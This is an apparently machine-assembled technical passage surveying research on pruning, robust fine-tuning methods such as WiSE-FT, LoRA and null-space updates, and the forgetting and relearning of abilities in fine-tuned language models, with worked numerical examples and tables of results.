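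*Lost in Pruning* (2021) uses prune potential to measure the problem. This is the largest share of a network's weights that pruning can remove while keeping a similar loss on a given kind of data. For example, a network's prune potential might be 90% on familiar images but only 60% on noisy ones. Pruning 80% of the weights would then look safe in an ID test but raise the loss on noisy images.

Diffenderfer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of pruning method, but Kim's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Kim returned ResNet-18 tickets to their original starting values and tested them on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version:

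| Weights removed | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 65.71% |
| 50% | 94.63% | 65.87% |
| 80% | 94.46% | 64.14% |
| 90% | 94.13% | 62.94% |
| 95% | 93.38% | 61.52% |

Tickets lost no robustness at 50% sparsity, but they lost progressively more as sparsity increased beyond that. At 80%, clean accuracy fell by 0.16 points and corrupted accuracy by 1.57. In a separate comparison at 80%, the full network reached 72.4% on corrupted images, one-shot magnitude pruning 71.9% and the ticket 71.3%, so the simpler pruning method scored higher than the lottery ticket procedure. Kim's tables don't include the variation in corrupted accuracy between runs, and changing the seed alone can alter accuracy on some corruptions by a few points. The small differences between methods are therefore less convincing than the steady decline with sparsity.

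The same comparison also gives little support to the idea of lucky starting values. On clean images, the ticket reached 94.39% accuracy, the same mask with new random values reached 94.33%, and a random mask with a set number of weights per layer reached 94.34%. At this sparsity, ResNet-18 apparently had enough weights left that neither the original values nor the ticket's mask mattered much.

Results on adversarial robustness are similarly mixed. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that, for certain controllers trained by reinforcement learning, pruning alone can't worsen a guaranteed limit on the harm an attacker can do, though training after pruning can. In tests with simulated robots, one controller's robustness rose until about 40% of its weights had been pruned, while another's rose at first but collapsed beyond 50%.

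### The weights outside the ticket

Frankle and Carbin conjecture that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork, but did not test this. A subnetwork's ability to learn the task alone doesn't show that it does most of the learning inside the full network. It also doesn't show that the other weights stayed at their starting values, because magnitude pruning selects weights by their final size, regardless of how far they moved.

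Suppose plain gradient descent produces the following weights, and pruning removes those smaller than 0.1:

| Input pixel | Starting weight | Trained weight | Result of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always black in training | 0.02 | 0.02 | Removed |
| Always black in training | 0.50 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Varies in training | 0.50 | 0.02 | Removed |
| Varies in training | 0.02 | 0.50 | Kept |

The second weight never moved, but it is still part of the ticket. Retraining doesn't change it either, so it can still disturb the output if its pixel is bright in a test image. The third weight moved a long way but was pruned. The bulk is also different, because its directions can combine many weights, while a mask keeps or removes weights one at a time.

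Zhou and colleagues have direct evidence that setting the removed weights to zero affects how well a pruned network performs. When they froze these weights at their starting values instead, the networks generally did worse, even on familiar images, except perhaps at very high sparsity. They then set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. This worked as well as the usual procedure at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Part of the benefit of pruning therefore seems to come from setting weights to zero that training had already moved in that direction.

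A sparse network also differs from a sparse update, which leaves most weights at their pre-trained values. Those weights still affect the output, whereas pruned weights do not. Researchers have reported sparse updates in language models trained by reinforcement learning.

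## How can a network learn a new task and keep its pre-trained robustness?

Most methods for robust fine-tuning, like sparse updates, keep part of the pre-trained network fixed or nearly fixed while the rest adapts. Depending on the method, that part may be the weights, the features, whole layers or particular directions.

These methods have two goals, and a method can achieve one without the other. One goal is OOD accuracy on the new task, such as recognising sketches after fine-tuning on photographs. The other is to keep old abilities, such as telling types of car apart after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Researchers call the loss of these abilities "forgetting".

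### Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights

The simplest method adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ denotes the pre-trained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖θ‖² instead, so it pulls the weights towards zero.

Suppose the linear model with true weights (2, 1) starts from weights (0.4, 1.5) and trains on one input, (1, 0), with target 2. With loss ½(w₁ − 2)² and λ = 0.05, the distance penalty gives weights of about (1.85, 1.5), while weight decay of the same strength gives (1.82, 0). On the input (1, 1), where the correct output is 3, the first model outputs 3.35 and the second 1.82.

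Plain gradient descent would also have kept the weight of 1.5, so the penalty adds little in a linear model. It can do more in a network with separate features and head. In the one-feature example of feature distortion, fine-tuning changed the feature weights from (1, 1) to (1.60, 1), and the output on the unfamiliar input was 1.25 instead of 2. Suppose we penalise changes to the feature weights but not to the new head v:

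(vb₁ − 2)² + λ(b₁ − 1)²

This is zero only when b₁ = 1 and v = 2, which gives the correct output on both inputs. Any positive λ has the same minimum, but with a small λ, training first reaches the distorted solution and then moves slowly to the minimum. That fits Boursier and Flammarion's finding that a penalty on feature changes reduced distortion but needed more training. Penalising changes to the head as well would do harm here, because it would pull the head towards its arbitrary starting value of zero.

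The features in this example are perfect, so keeping them fixed does no harm, but real features usually need some adjustment. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with distance penalties of various strengths. None of the penalties gave a better combination of accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images than averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

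It was also hard to choose a learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning. Two learning rates produced models whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift, so ImageNet accuracy alone was not enough to identify the more robust setting.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues call their averaging method WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes the network as usual, which gives weights θ₁, and then computes

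θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α to 0 gives the pre-trained network and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute, and trying another α requires no further training.

If the loss is quadratic, a distance penalty also produces an average, but with a different α for each direction. The effective α in a direction with curvature h is h/(h + 2λ). With λ = 0.05, α is 0.91 when the curvature is 1 and 0.09 when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore keeps the changes that the new data strongly support and undoes most of the others, whereas WiSE-FT shrinks every change by the same factor.

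WiSE-FT needs a pre-trained network that can already attempt the task. CLIP can do this by comparing images with text descriptions of the classes (zero-shot classification). The table shows the results for a large CLIP model. The last column is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifts |
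|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging raised accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 points over the fine-tuned model, and the paper reports a gain of 4 to 6 points over earlier work. The averaged model was also more accurate than either of the two models it combined, both on ImageNet and under shift.

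The benefit of averaging the weights is easiest to see when only the head changes, because it is then the same as averaging the outputs. Suppose there are two classes. On a photograph, the fine-tuned head scores the correct class 3 points above the wrong one, while the pre-trained head scores it 1 point below. On a sketch, the fine-tuned head scores the correct class 1 point below the wrong one, while the pre-trained head scores it 3 points above. Each head classifies only one of the images correctly, but their average scores the correct class 1 point above the wrong one on both.

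Averaging works here because each head is more confident where it is right. Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot head was more confident under distribution shift, while the fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the average followed the zero-shot head more often on most of the shifted datasets. The exception was ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

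This argument does not apply to averaging all of a network's weights, because the network's output is not linear in them. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts typically gives accuracy no better than chance. Fine-tuning seems to avoid this by staying in a region where networks on the straight line back to θ₀ have low error, as in linear mode connectivity. At every α tested, the averaged network was at least as accurate as the α-weighted average of the two endpoint accuracies. Why networks along this line also do so well on shifted images remains an open question.

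On six further shifts, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 beat fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points in distribution. The gain was 6.2 points on one of the six, iWildCam, the wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

A later comparison on iWildCam was less favourable to WiSE-FT. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller CLIP model and measured the F1 score, which penalises both missed animals and false identifications. Under shift, zero-shot CLIP scored 11.0, fine-tuning scored 35.6, and WiSE-FT scored 30.8 with α = 0.5 and 33.1 with the best α (0.8).

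Since α = 1 returns the fine-tuned model, the best average should not score below it. The fine-tuning score came from an earlier paper, so the two scores probably come from different training runs. The rise from 30.8 to 33.1 is better evidence, and it suggests that the average gets worse when a weak pre-trained model makes up a large share of it.

### Holding the features in place

Weights can change a great deal without changing the features, and small weight changes can have large effects. A feature penalty therefore acts on the features themselves:

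L(θ) + λ‖r(x) − r₀(x)‖²

Here r₀(x) denotes the pre-trained network's features for a training image x, and r(x) denotes the current features. Yang and Park regularised the city networks similarly, but they updated the reference features periodically.

Morelli and colleagues compared several such penalties with their own more selective one, SAE-FT. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder". SAE-FT penalises feature changes that the dictionary can't express, and it penalises activating concepts that were inactive for an image before fine-tuning. The network can still strengthen or weaken concepts that were already active. To recognise a fire engine, for example, it can give more weight to the ladder and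 less to the red paint.

Fine-tuning can also protect features by keeping the pre-training objective. CLIP is pre-trained to match images to their captions. FLYP ("fine-tune like you pre-train") turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and continues this training. It needs no new randomly initialised head, which removes one cause of feature distortion.

The table compares these methods on the same CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifts are the five used for WiSE-FT, except ObjectNet. The last column gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL, without training on any of them.

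| Method | ImageNet | Four shifts | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 83.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 85.0% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 87.8% |

The simple squared penalty reached 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% under shift, almost the same as SAE-FT. Most of the other figures came from earlier papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The evidence supports limiting feature change but gives little reason to prefer one good method over another on these shifts.

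Preserving the pre-trained features more closely does not necessarily make a network more robust either. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of features have the same geometry, similarity to the pre-trained features was 0.40 after fine-tuning, 0.83 with WiSE-FT and 1.00 with the squared penalty. Yet WiSE-FT and the squared penalty were almost equally accurate under distribution shift.

On iWildCam, where the pre-trained features are less suitable, the squared penalty scored 34.7 under distribution shift, slightly below fine-tuning. SAE-FT scored 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. SAE-FT can reweight existing concepts, which may have helped.

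A penalty on training images also leaves the features of unfamiliar images largely unconstrained. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) addressed this by applying the penalty to altered images. If all the butterflies in the training data sit on flowers, a network may learn to recognise the flowers. Xiao and colleagues replaced either the butterfly or its surroundings with patches from other images, then trained the network to match the pre-trained features on the result. The loss is

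L_task(x) + β‖r(x′) − r₀(x′)‖²

where x′ is the altered version of x. Replacing the main object generally gave the best robustness. They report higher average OOD accuracy than earlier methods for CLIP, and averaging the result with the pre-trained weights hardly improved it further. The penalty may already have provided most of the benefit that averaging usually brings.

### Training only some layers

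Freezing early layers keeps their features fixed exactly. Whether this helps depends on what has changed between pre-training and the new task. Suppose a pre-trained network computes a(2x₁ + 3x₂), where a = 1 is its first layer and (2, 3) is its head. The only new training example has input (1, 0) and answer 4, but the network outputs 2. At least two changes in the world could explain this:

| What changed | Correct output on (0, 1) | After training only a | After training only the head |
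|---|---|---|---|
| The camera now halves every pixel value | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| The first input now counts twice as much | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Training the first layer suits a change in how the inputs look, and training the head suits a change in how the features relate to the answer. Either can fit the training example, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the shift or data from it. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, freezing the layer that changed especially strongly during ordinary fine-tuning made the collapse worse, so how far a layer moves may be a poor guide to whether to freeze it.

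Retraining only the head can stop a network from relying on spurious features. In the example with separate animal and setting features, the best head ignores the setting once the data include some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. If all four combinations are equally common, a head that starts at zero doesn't rely on the setting at any point in training. Deep feature reweighting, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined with pre-training on satellite images, works the same way.

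The method fails if the features don't separate the animal from the setting. Suppose the network's only feature is a + s, where a is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and s is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. The best head weight is ½, and the output for an outdoor cat is zero, so the network would have to change its features.

The method also depends on balanced data. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, linear probing on ordinary ImageNet data raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 70.5% to 75.8% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 89.0% to 85.3%. Averaging the new head with the zero-shot head raised mean accuracy across all five shifts from 72.6% to 75.9%.

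### OOD accuracy and old abilities can diverge

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned another small CLIP model on ImageNet and measured performance on both goals. They compared several methods, including TPGM and SPD, which keep the weights close to their pre-trained values. The shifts in the table are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R. The other datasets include cars, aircraft, flowers, pets and satellite images.

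| Method | ImageNet | Three shifts | Eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 63.4% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 56.3% | 54.4% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| SPD | 73.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 56.9% | 58.2% |

FLYP did slightly better than zero-shot CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet but 4.9 points worse on the other datasets. Chopra and colleagues also give a single OOD average for each method, which seems to combine the last two columns. That average is 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 55.3% for FLYP, so it doesn't show FLYP's gain on the new task.

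FLYP appears to keep old abilities better in Morelli and colleagues' results than in Chopra and colleagues', perhaps because the researchers tested different abilities. In Chopra and colleagues' results, FLYP's accuracy at identifying types of car fell from 51.5% to 33.7%, but its accuracy rose slightly on Caltech-101 and STL, the two datasets both studies used.

WiSE-FT kept old abilities best but scored 4.7 points lower on ImageNet than fine-tuning, though it had not scored lower in the earlier experiments. The choice of α may explain this. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.38 times the size of the pre-trained weights, and WiSE-FT moved them by 0.08 times. If both used the same fine-tuned model, α was only about 0.2.

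The average over three shifts also hides large changes in opposite directions. Fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on ImageNet-V2 and lost 8.0 on ImageNet-R. On two sets of naturally difficult photographs not in the table, average accuracy was 35.3% before fine-tuning, 25.8% after it, and 36.2% with WiSE-FT.

None of the methods in the table protected against small adversarial changes to the images. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images was already 0%, so there was no such robustness to preserve. Chopra and colleagues' method, GRACE, trains on attacked images and reached 25.4% under attack. Its accuracy was 54.4% on the three shifts, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's, and fell to 22.7% on the difficult photographs.

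### Keeping updates away from old inputs

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how many directions an update can use. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA with a rank of 8 reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to about 66,000. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, cite earlier work that found LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning. But a low rank restricts only the number of directions in which the weights can change, and even a single badly chosen direction can damage an old ability.

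Null-space methods choose the directions using old inputs. If the columns of X are a layer's inputs on old data, the update ΔW has to satisfy

ΔW X = 0

If each row of the weight change ΔW is orthogonal to every old input, the layer's output on those inputs stays exactly the same. For example, if every old input is a multiple of (1, 1), each row of ΔW must be a multiple of (1, −1). This is the reverse of the frozen subspace, because the method trains only in directions that the old data lack.

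Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Past, Future, All at Once* that this condition is too strict. Suppose the layer has 4,096 inputs and the old data consist of 100 texts of 50 tokens each. These texts would give 5,000 input vectors, which could easily span all 4,096 directions, and then the only update allowed would be zero.

Zheng and colleagues instead require only that the loss on each old example stay the same to first order. This gives 100 constraints on 16.8 million weights. Let each row of J be the gradient of the loss on one old example. After fine-tuning, their method, JANUS, replaces the total weight change Δθ with

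Δθ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹JΔθ

This removes the part of the weight change that would affect the old losses. For example, if the only old gradient is (1, 1) and fine-tuning changed the weights by (2, 1), the corrected change is (0.5, −0.5).

However, a first-order condition can allow serious damage. If the old loss is 50w² and the pre-trained weight is w = 0, the gradient is zero, so JANUS allows any change, but moving w to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. To reduce this problem, Zheng and colleagues apply the change in several steps, recalculate the gradients each time and shorten a step if the gradient directions shift too much. They report almost complete recovery of old knowledge with little loss on the new task.

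### Which singular directions are safe to change?

Other methods try to find safe directions using only the pre-trained weights. They split a weight matrix into components, one for each singular value, and a larger value means a stronger component. Recent papers differ on which components to change.

PiSSA starts LoRA from the strongest components to learn the new task quickly. MiLoRA starts from the weakest, on the assumption that pre-training made less use of them. Quercia and colleagues tested the range between these extremes by fine-tuning 32 components at a time in a vision transformer with 768 components per matrix. They pre-trained it on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Caltech-101 and other datasets. Forgetting was greatest at both ends of the range and least in the middle, while maximum accuracy on the new task was similar throughout.

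The damage from training the weakest components is surprising, because deleting them from the pre-trained network did little harm. Quercia and colleagues found that training either end also changed the strongest components, because the trained directions rotated into the others. An update can therefore become harmful even if it starts in a safe direction.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects the strongest components throughout training with the penalty

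λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

where Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k strongest output and input directions. If k covers every component, this becomes the ordinary distance penalty. The paper fine-tuned language models on mathematics and tested them on general knowledge, following instructions and safety. It calls these tests OOD, but they mostly measure old abilities. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average on these tests was 54.1 before fine-tuning, 52.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.4 with the penalty. Mathematics also improved, from 37.8 with ordinary fine-tuning to 39.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty raised the general average by only 0.1.

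The evidence only partly supports protecting these components. The paper estimates sensitivity from squared gradients. In the first attention layer, a block of the strongest components held 5% of the matrix's entries and accounted for about 20% of the estimated sensitivity, which leaves about 80% outside the block.

*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) also relies on the pre-trained weights. It changes W₀ to W₀(I + Λ), where Λ is diagonal, so it only rescales each input feature of the layer. This keeps the layer's outputs within the column space of W₀, the set of outputs W₀ can produce. But if W₀ is square and has no zero singular values, it can produce every output, so the restriction excludes nothing unless one treats the smallest singular values as zero. The small number of trainable values may explain more of the reduced forgetting that Wang and colleagues report than this restriction does.

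Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* that weights alone can't show which directions are safe to change. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and its inputs in pre-training were typically 0.01 and 100. The outputs are then 0.1 and 10. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the first output by 0.001 and the second by 10, so changing the smaller weight disrupts the layer's old behaviour much more.

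Their method therefore scores each input direction v by

(vᵀC_task v) / (vᵀC_pre v)

where C_task and C_pre measure how strongly the layer's inputs vary on the new task and on pre-training data. A high score means that a change would affect the new task much more than old behaviour. The method multiplies the update along each direction by γ/(γ + λ), where γ is the score. With λ = 1, a direction with a score of 10 keeps 91% of its update, while one with a score of 0.5 keeps 33%. Since the original pre-training data are rarely available, the researchers use text generated by the pre-trained model instead.

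Kim and colleagues compared several earlier methods by fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics. The knowledge score is the average result on three question-answering tests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Choice of directions | Knowledge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Low rank only | 17.7 | 42.9 |
| MiLoRA | Starts from the weakest components | 19.5 | 40.5 |
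| OPLoRA | Avoids the strongest components | 19.8 | 31.5 |
| LoRA-Null | Starts from directions chosen using old activations | 21.2 | 43.9 |

The original model's knowledge score was 25.1. LoRA-Null did best on both measures, which supports using activations as well as weights. But CorDA, which also chooses its starting directions from activations, scored only 20.1 and 40.3, so using activations doesn't by itself guarantee a better result.

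The low-rank version of Kim and colleagues' own method had a knowledge score of 26.1, slightly above the original model's. The score is an average of three tests, so it can rise despite some forgetting. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 52.5% to 49.2%, while accuracy on WebQS rose from 5.9% to 12.0%.

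## What remains of pre-training after a language model is fine-tuned?

A fine-tuned language model can stop doing something it used to do while most of its weights and internal representations stay nearly the same. A low score on an old task shows forgetting, but not whether the model has lost the ability or just no longer uses it. How quickly the model relearns the task with further training gives some evidence about this. Neither the score nor the relearning speed measures OOD generalisation on the new task.

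### How many parameters change?

After pre-training, language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to reproduce given answers, and often reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model typically writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after each stage. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

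The RL changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices and had almost full rank, at more than 99% of the maximum in the four models measured. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, changing only the four diagonal entries of a 4 × 4 matrix alters a quarter of its entries, but the change has the maximum rank of 4. By contrast, a rank-1 LoRA update can alter all 16 entries.

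The sparsity seems to depend more on the training data than on RL itself. The table includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as RL, although the model doesn't write new answers during training.

| Training method | Are the answers typical of the model? | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own selected answers | Yes | 91.2% |
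| Supervised, on other answers | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on the same data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | No | 7.7% |

These results come from models that differed in more than their data. Still, the pattern makes sense, because learning answers to which a model already gives high probability should require smaller changes. A penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to its starting point made little difference. RL left 69.8% of parameters unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

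### Does rounding hide small changes?

All these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight stored as 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction.

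Mukherjee and colleagues also treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance has no effect on weights larger than about 0.002, because neighbouring bfloat16 values in that range are further apart than the tolerance. For these weights, "unchanged" means that any change was lost in rounding.

Rounding could also contribute to findings about normalisation layers and the rank of updates. RL hardly changed the weights of the normalisation layers, which usually start at 1, where bfloat16 values are much further apart than they are near zero. Rounding can also raise the rank of an update. Suppose the true change to a 2 × 2 matrix, measured in rounding steps, has rows (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.2). Its rank is 1, because the second row is twice the first. Rounding to whole steps gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), which leaves one entry unchanged but raises the rank to 2.

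However, rounding alone can't explain the sparsity, because supervised fine-tuning changed most parameters in models stored in the same format. More likely, training on familiar answers produces small updates, and rounding then erases many of them. In one RL run, 72% of parameters never changed, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% ended with new values. Many of the 72% probably received gradients too small to change their stored values.

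### Why unchanged parameters can still behave differently

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged parameters were needed for learning by repeating two training runs from the same starting weights, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. With DPO, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from ordinary training, and with PRIME, an RL method, 90.5% did. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, though this means little for weights that training had moved by less than that.

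The test scores are stronger evidence. The restricted PRIME run scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. For DPO, restricted training averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training.

A frozen weight's effect on the output can still change, because it depends on the other weights. In the network b·a·x, changing a from 2 to 3 changes the output for every non-zero input, even if b stays fixed at a non-zero value. Feature distortion also relies on this dependence between weights. Even 5% of a model with 7 billion parameters is 350 million parameters.

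Other studies report that RL preserves a model's old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may help explain why. But training on answers the model was already likely to give could cause both the sparsity and the reduced forgetting, and counting changed parameters can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

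Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured behaviour and representations separately. They used an artificial grammar that builds each 16-token sequence from a single symbol through four rounds of expansion, each replacing every symbol with a pair. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They pre-trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. Nothing in these sequences contradicted the three omitted expansions.

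The model soon stopped writing with the deleted rules, whose share of its output fell from about half to nearly zero. But replacing part of a context with a deleted alternative of the same meaning still barely changed its internal state, and it could predict a permitted next token after a context written with deleted rules. Such contexts are OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, so the model still generalised to them after it had stopped producing them. Its representations and predictions both deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

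Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by how Adam moves the weights. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive steps point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

- d/η when the gradient has a consistent direction
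- (d/η)² when the steps are random noise

For example, with d = 0.01 and a learning rate of η = 0.0001, suppression takes 100 steps and drift takes 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these numbers to 200 and 40,000, so the gap widens.

The experiments agreed with this scaling. Across three values of the learning rate η, the time to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time to lose their representations was proportional to 1/η². In another test, the loss function stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then settled at a low but steady rate, while their representations declined on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression therefore didn't cause the representations to decline.

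Pulling the weights towards their pre-trained values slowed the drift, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations throughout the run. Weight decay could make the model lose them sooner. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, so a method that preserves representations doesn't necessarily preserve behaviour. In the grammar model, random differences between batches keep moving the weights even after the behaviour has settled, whereas familiar inputs produce almost no gradient in the bulk of the digit network.

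When training on the full grammar resumed while the representations were still intact, the model relearned all but the lowest level of rules faster than a new network could learn them. After the drift, only the top level kept this advantage. This result comes from a single run. Relearning began to slow before the representations declined, because longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a representation has disappeared.

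A language model with 34 million parameters, pre-trained on English and French, behaved similarly after fine-tuning on English alone. It had largely stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated mainly after step 100. A model fine-tuned for 100 steps regained French almost immediately when bilingual training resumed. A model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps or more took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had learned only English took to learn it for the first time.

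The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use particular formatting styles. They found a similar separation between behaviour and representation only in limited cases.

### Traces of earlier fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also leave traces that a behavioural test misses. For example, training a linear model with two weights from (0, 0) on the input (1, 1) with target 2 gives weights of (1, 1). Further training on the input (1, 0) with target 0 changes the weights to (0, 1). The output on (1, 0) is then 0, as it was before any training, but the output on (1, 1) is 1 instead of 0, so the model retains half of what it learned in the first stage.

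Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for similar traces of earlier training in language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model towards a behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, for 128 to 1,024 steps. They then trained it on the opposite behaviour, selected the checkpoint whose behavioural score was closest to its original level, and resumed the first kind of training from there. The longer a model had first been trained on the behaviour, the faster it relearned it. The pattern also appeared with negative reviews, safe answers and a broad tendency towards harmful answers.

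The explanation separates how often a model shows a behaviour from the way it does so. Suppose a model can give four replies, of which A and B are positive and C and D are negative. The table shows two models that are equally likely to give a positive reply.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Total positive | Initial gain from training on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.125 |
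| Trained on A, then reversed | 45% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.185 |

The last column shows the initial rate at which the total probability of positive replies rises, per unit of learning rate, when training adjusts the four reply scores directly. The second model improves 48% faster because it already favours the particular positive reply in the training data. Huang and colleagues describe this as the language-model counterpart of the leftover weights in linear theory.

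In one set of Gemma-2-2B runs, the reversed models gave safe answers from the first stage of training a higher probability than the base model did. The average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the base model, −1.152 in the model reversed after 128 initial steps and −1.041 in the model reversed after 1,024. Each token was therefore about 40% more probable (by geometric mean) after 1,024 initial steps than in the base model.

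Part of this increase may have come from the reverse training, which used the same kind of text. The comparison between 128 and 1,024 initial steps is therefore more informative, and it shows a smaller increase of about 12%. For positive film reviews, the increase was only 2%. The theory also assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, so it may not hold over long runs. The researchers didn't directly measure the forces in their theory.

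A new behaviour also lasted longer when the training data was more varied. Models trained to give the same reply to every unsafe request lost the behaviour faster than models trained on varied replies, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety.

### Learning from the same data earlier

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model retains a skill better through later fine-tuning if it sees some of the training data for that skill during pre-training. They pre-trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on general web text, using about 10 billion tokens for the smaller model. They then trained each model on a target skill and fine-tuned it on something else.

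One experiment tested how much language models forget about music texts after fine-tuning on chemistry texts. The researchers included different amounts of the music data in pre-training, from none to all of it, then trained every model on the full music set until its loss stopped improving. The models then predicted music texts almost equally well, but after fine-tuning on chemistry, those that had seen more music data during pre-training had forgotten less. Even the largest music set had only 300 million tokens, or about 3% of the pre-training total.

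The models with early exposure had also seen the music data more often. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues therefore fixed the total at one pass through the music data and varied how much of it came during pre-training. Saving all of it for the later stage gave the lowest music loss immediately afterwards, but retained performance improved consistently as more of the data moved into pre-training. They place the best split between the two extremes, and it seems to be a compromise between learning the skill well at first and keeping it.

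The researchers explain the benefit of early exposure with a two-layer linear model like the one in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, where features the model hasn't learned in pre-training stay at zero during later training. Without early exposure, the model therefore has to learn the target task by changing features shared with other tasks, and later fine-tuning overwrites those changes.

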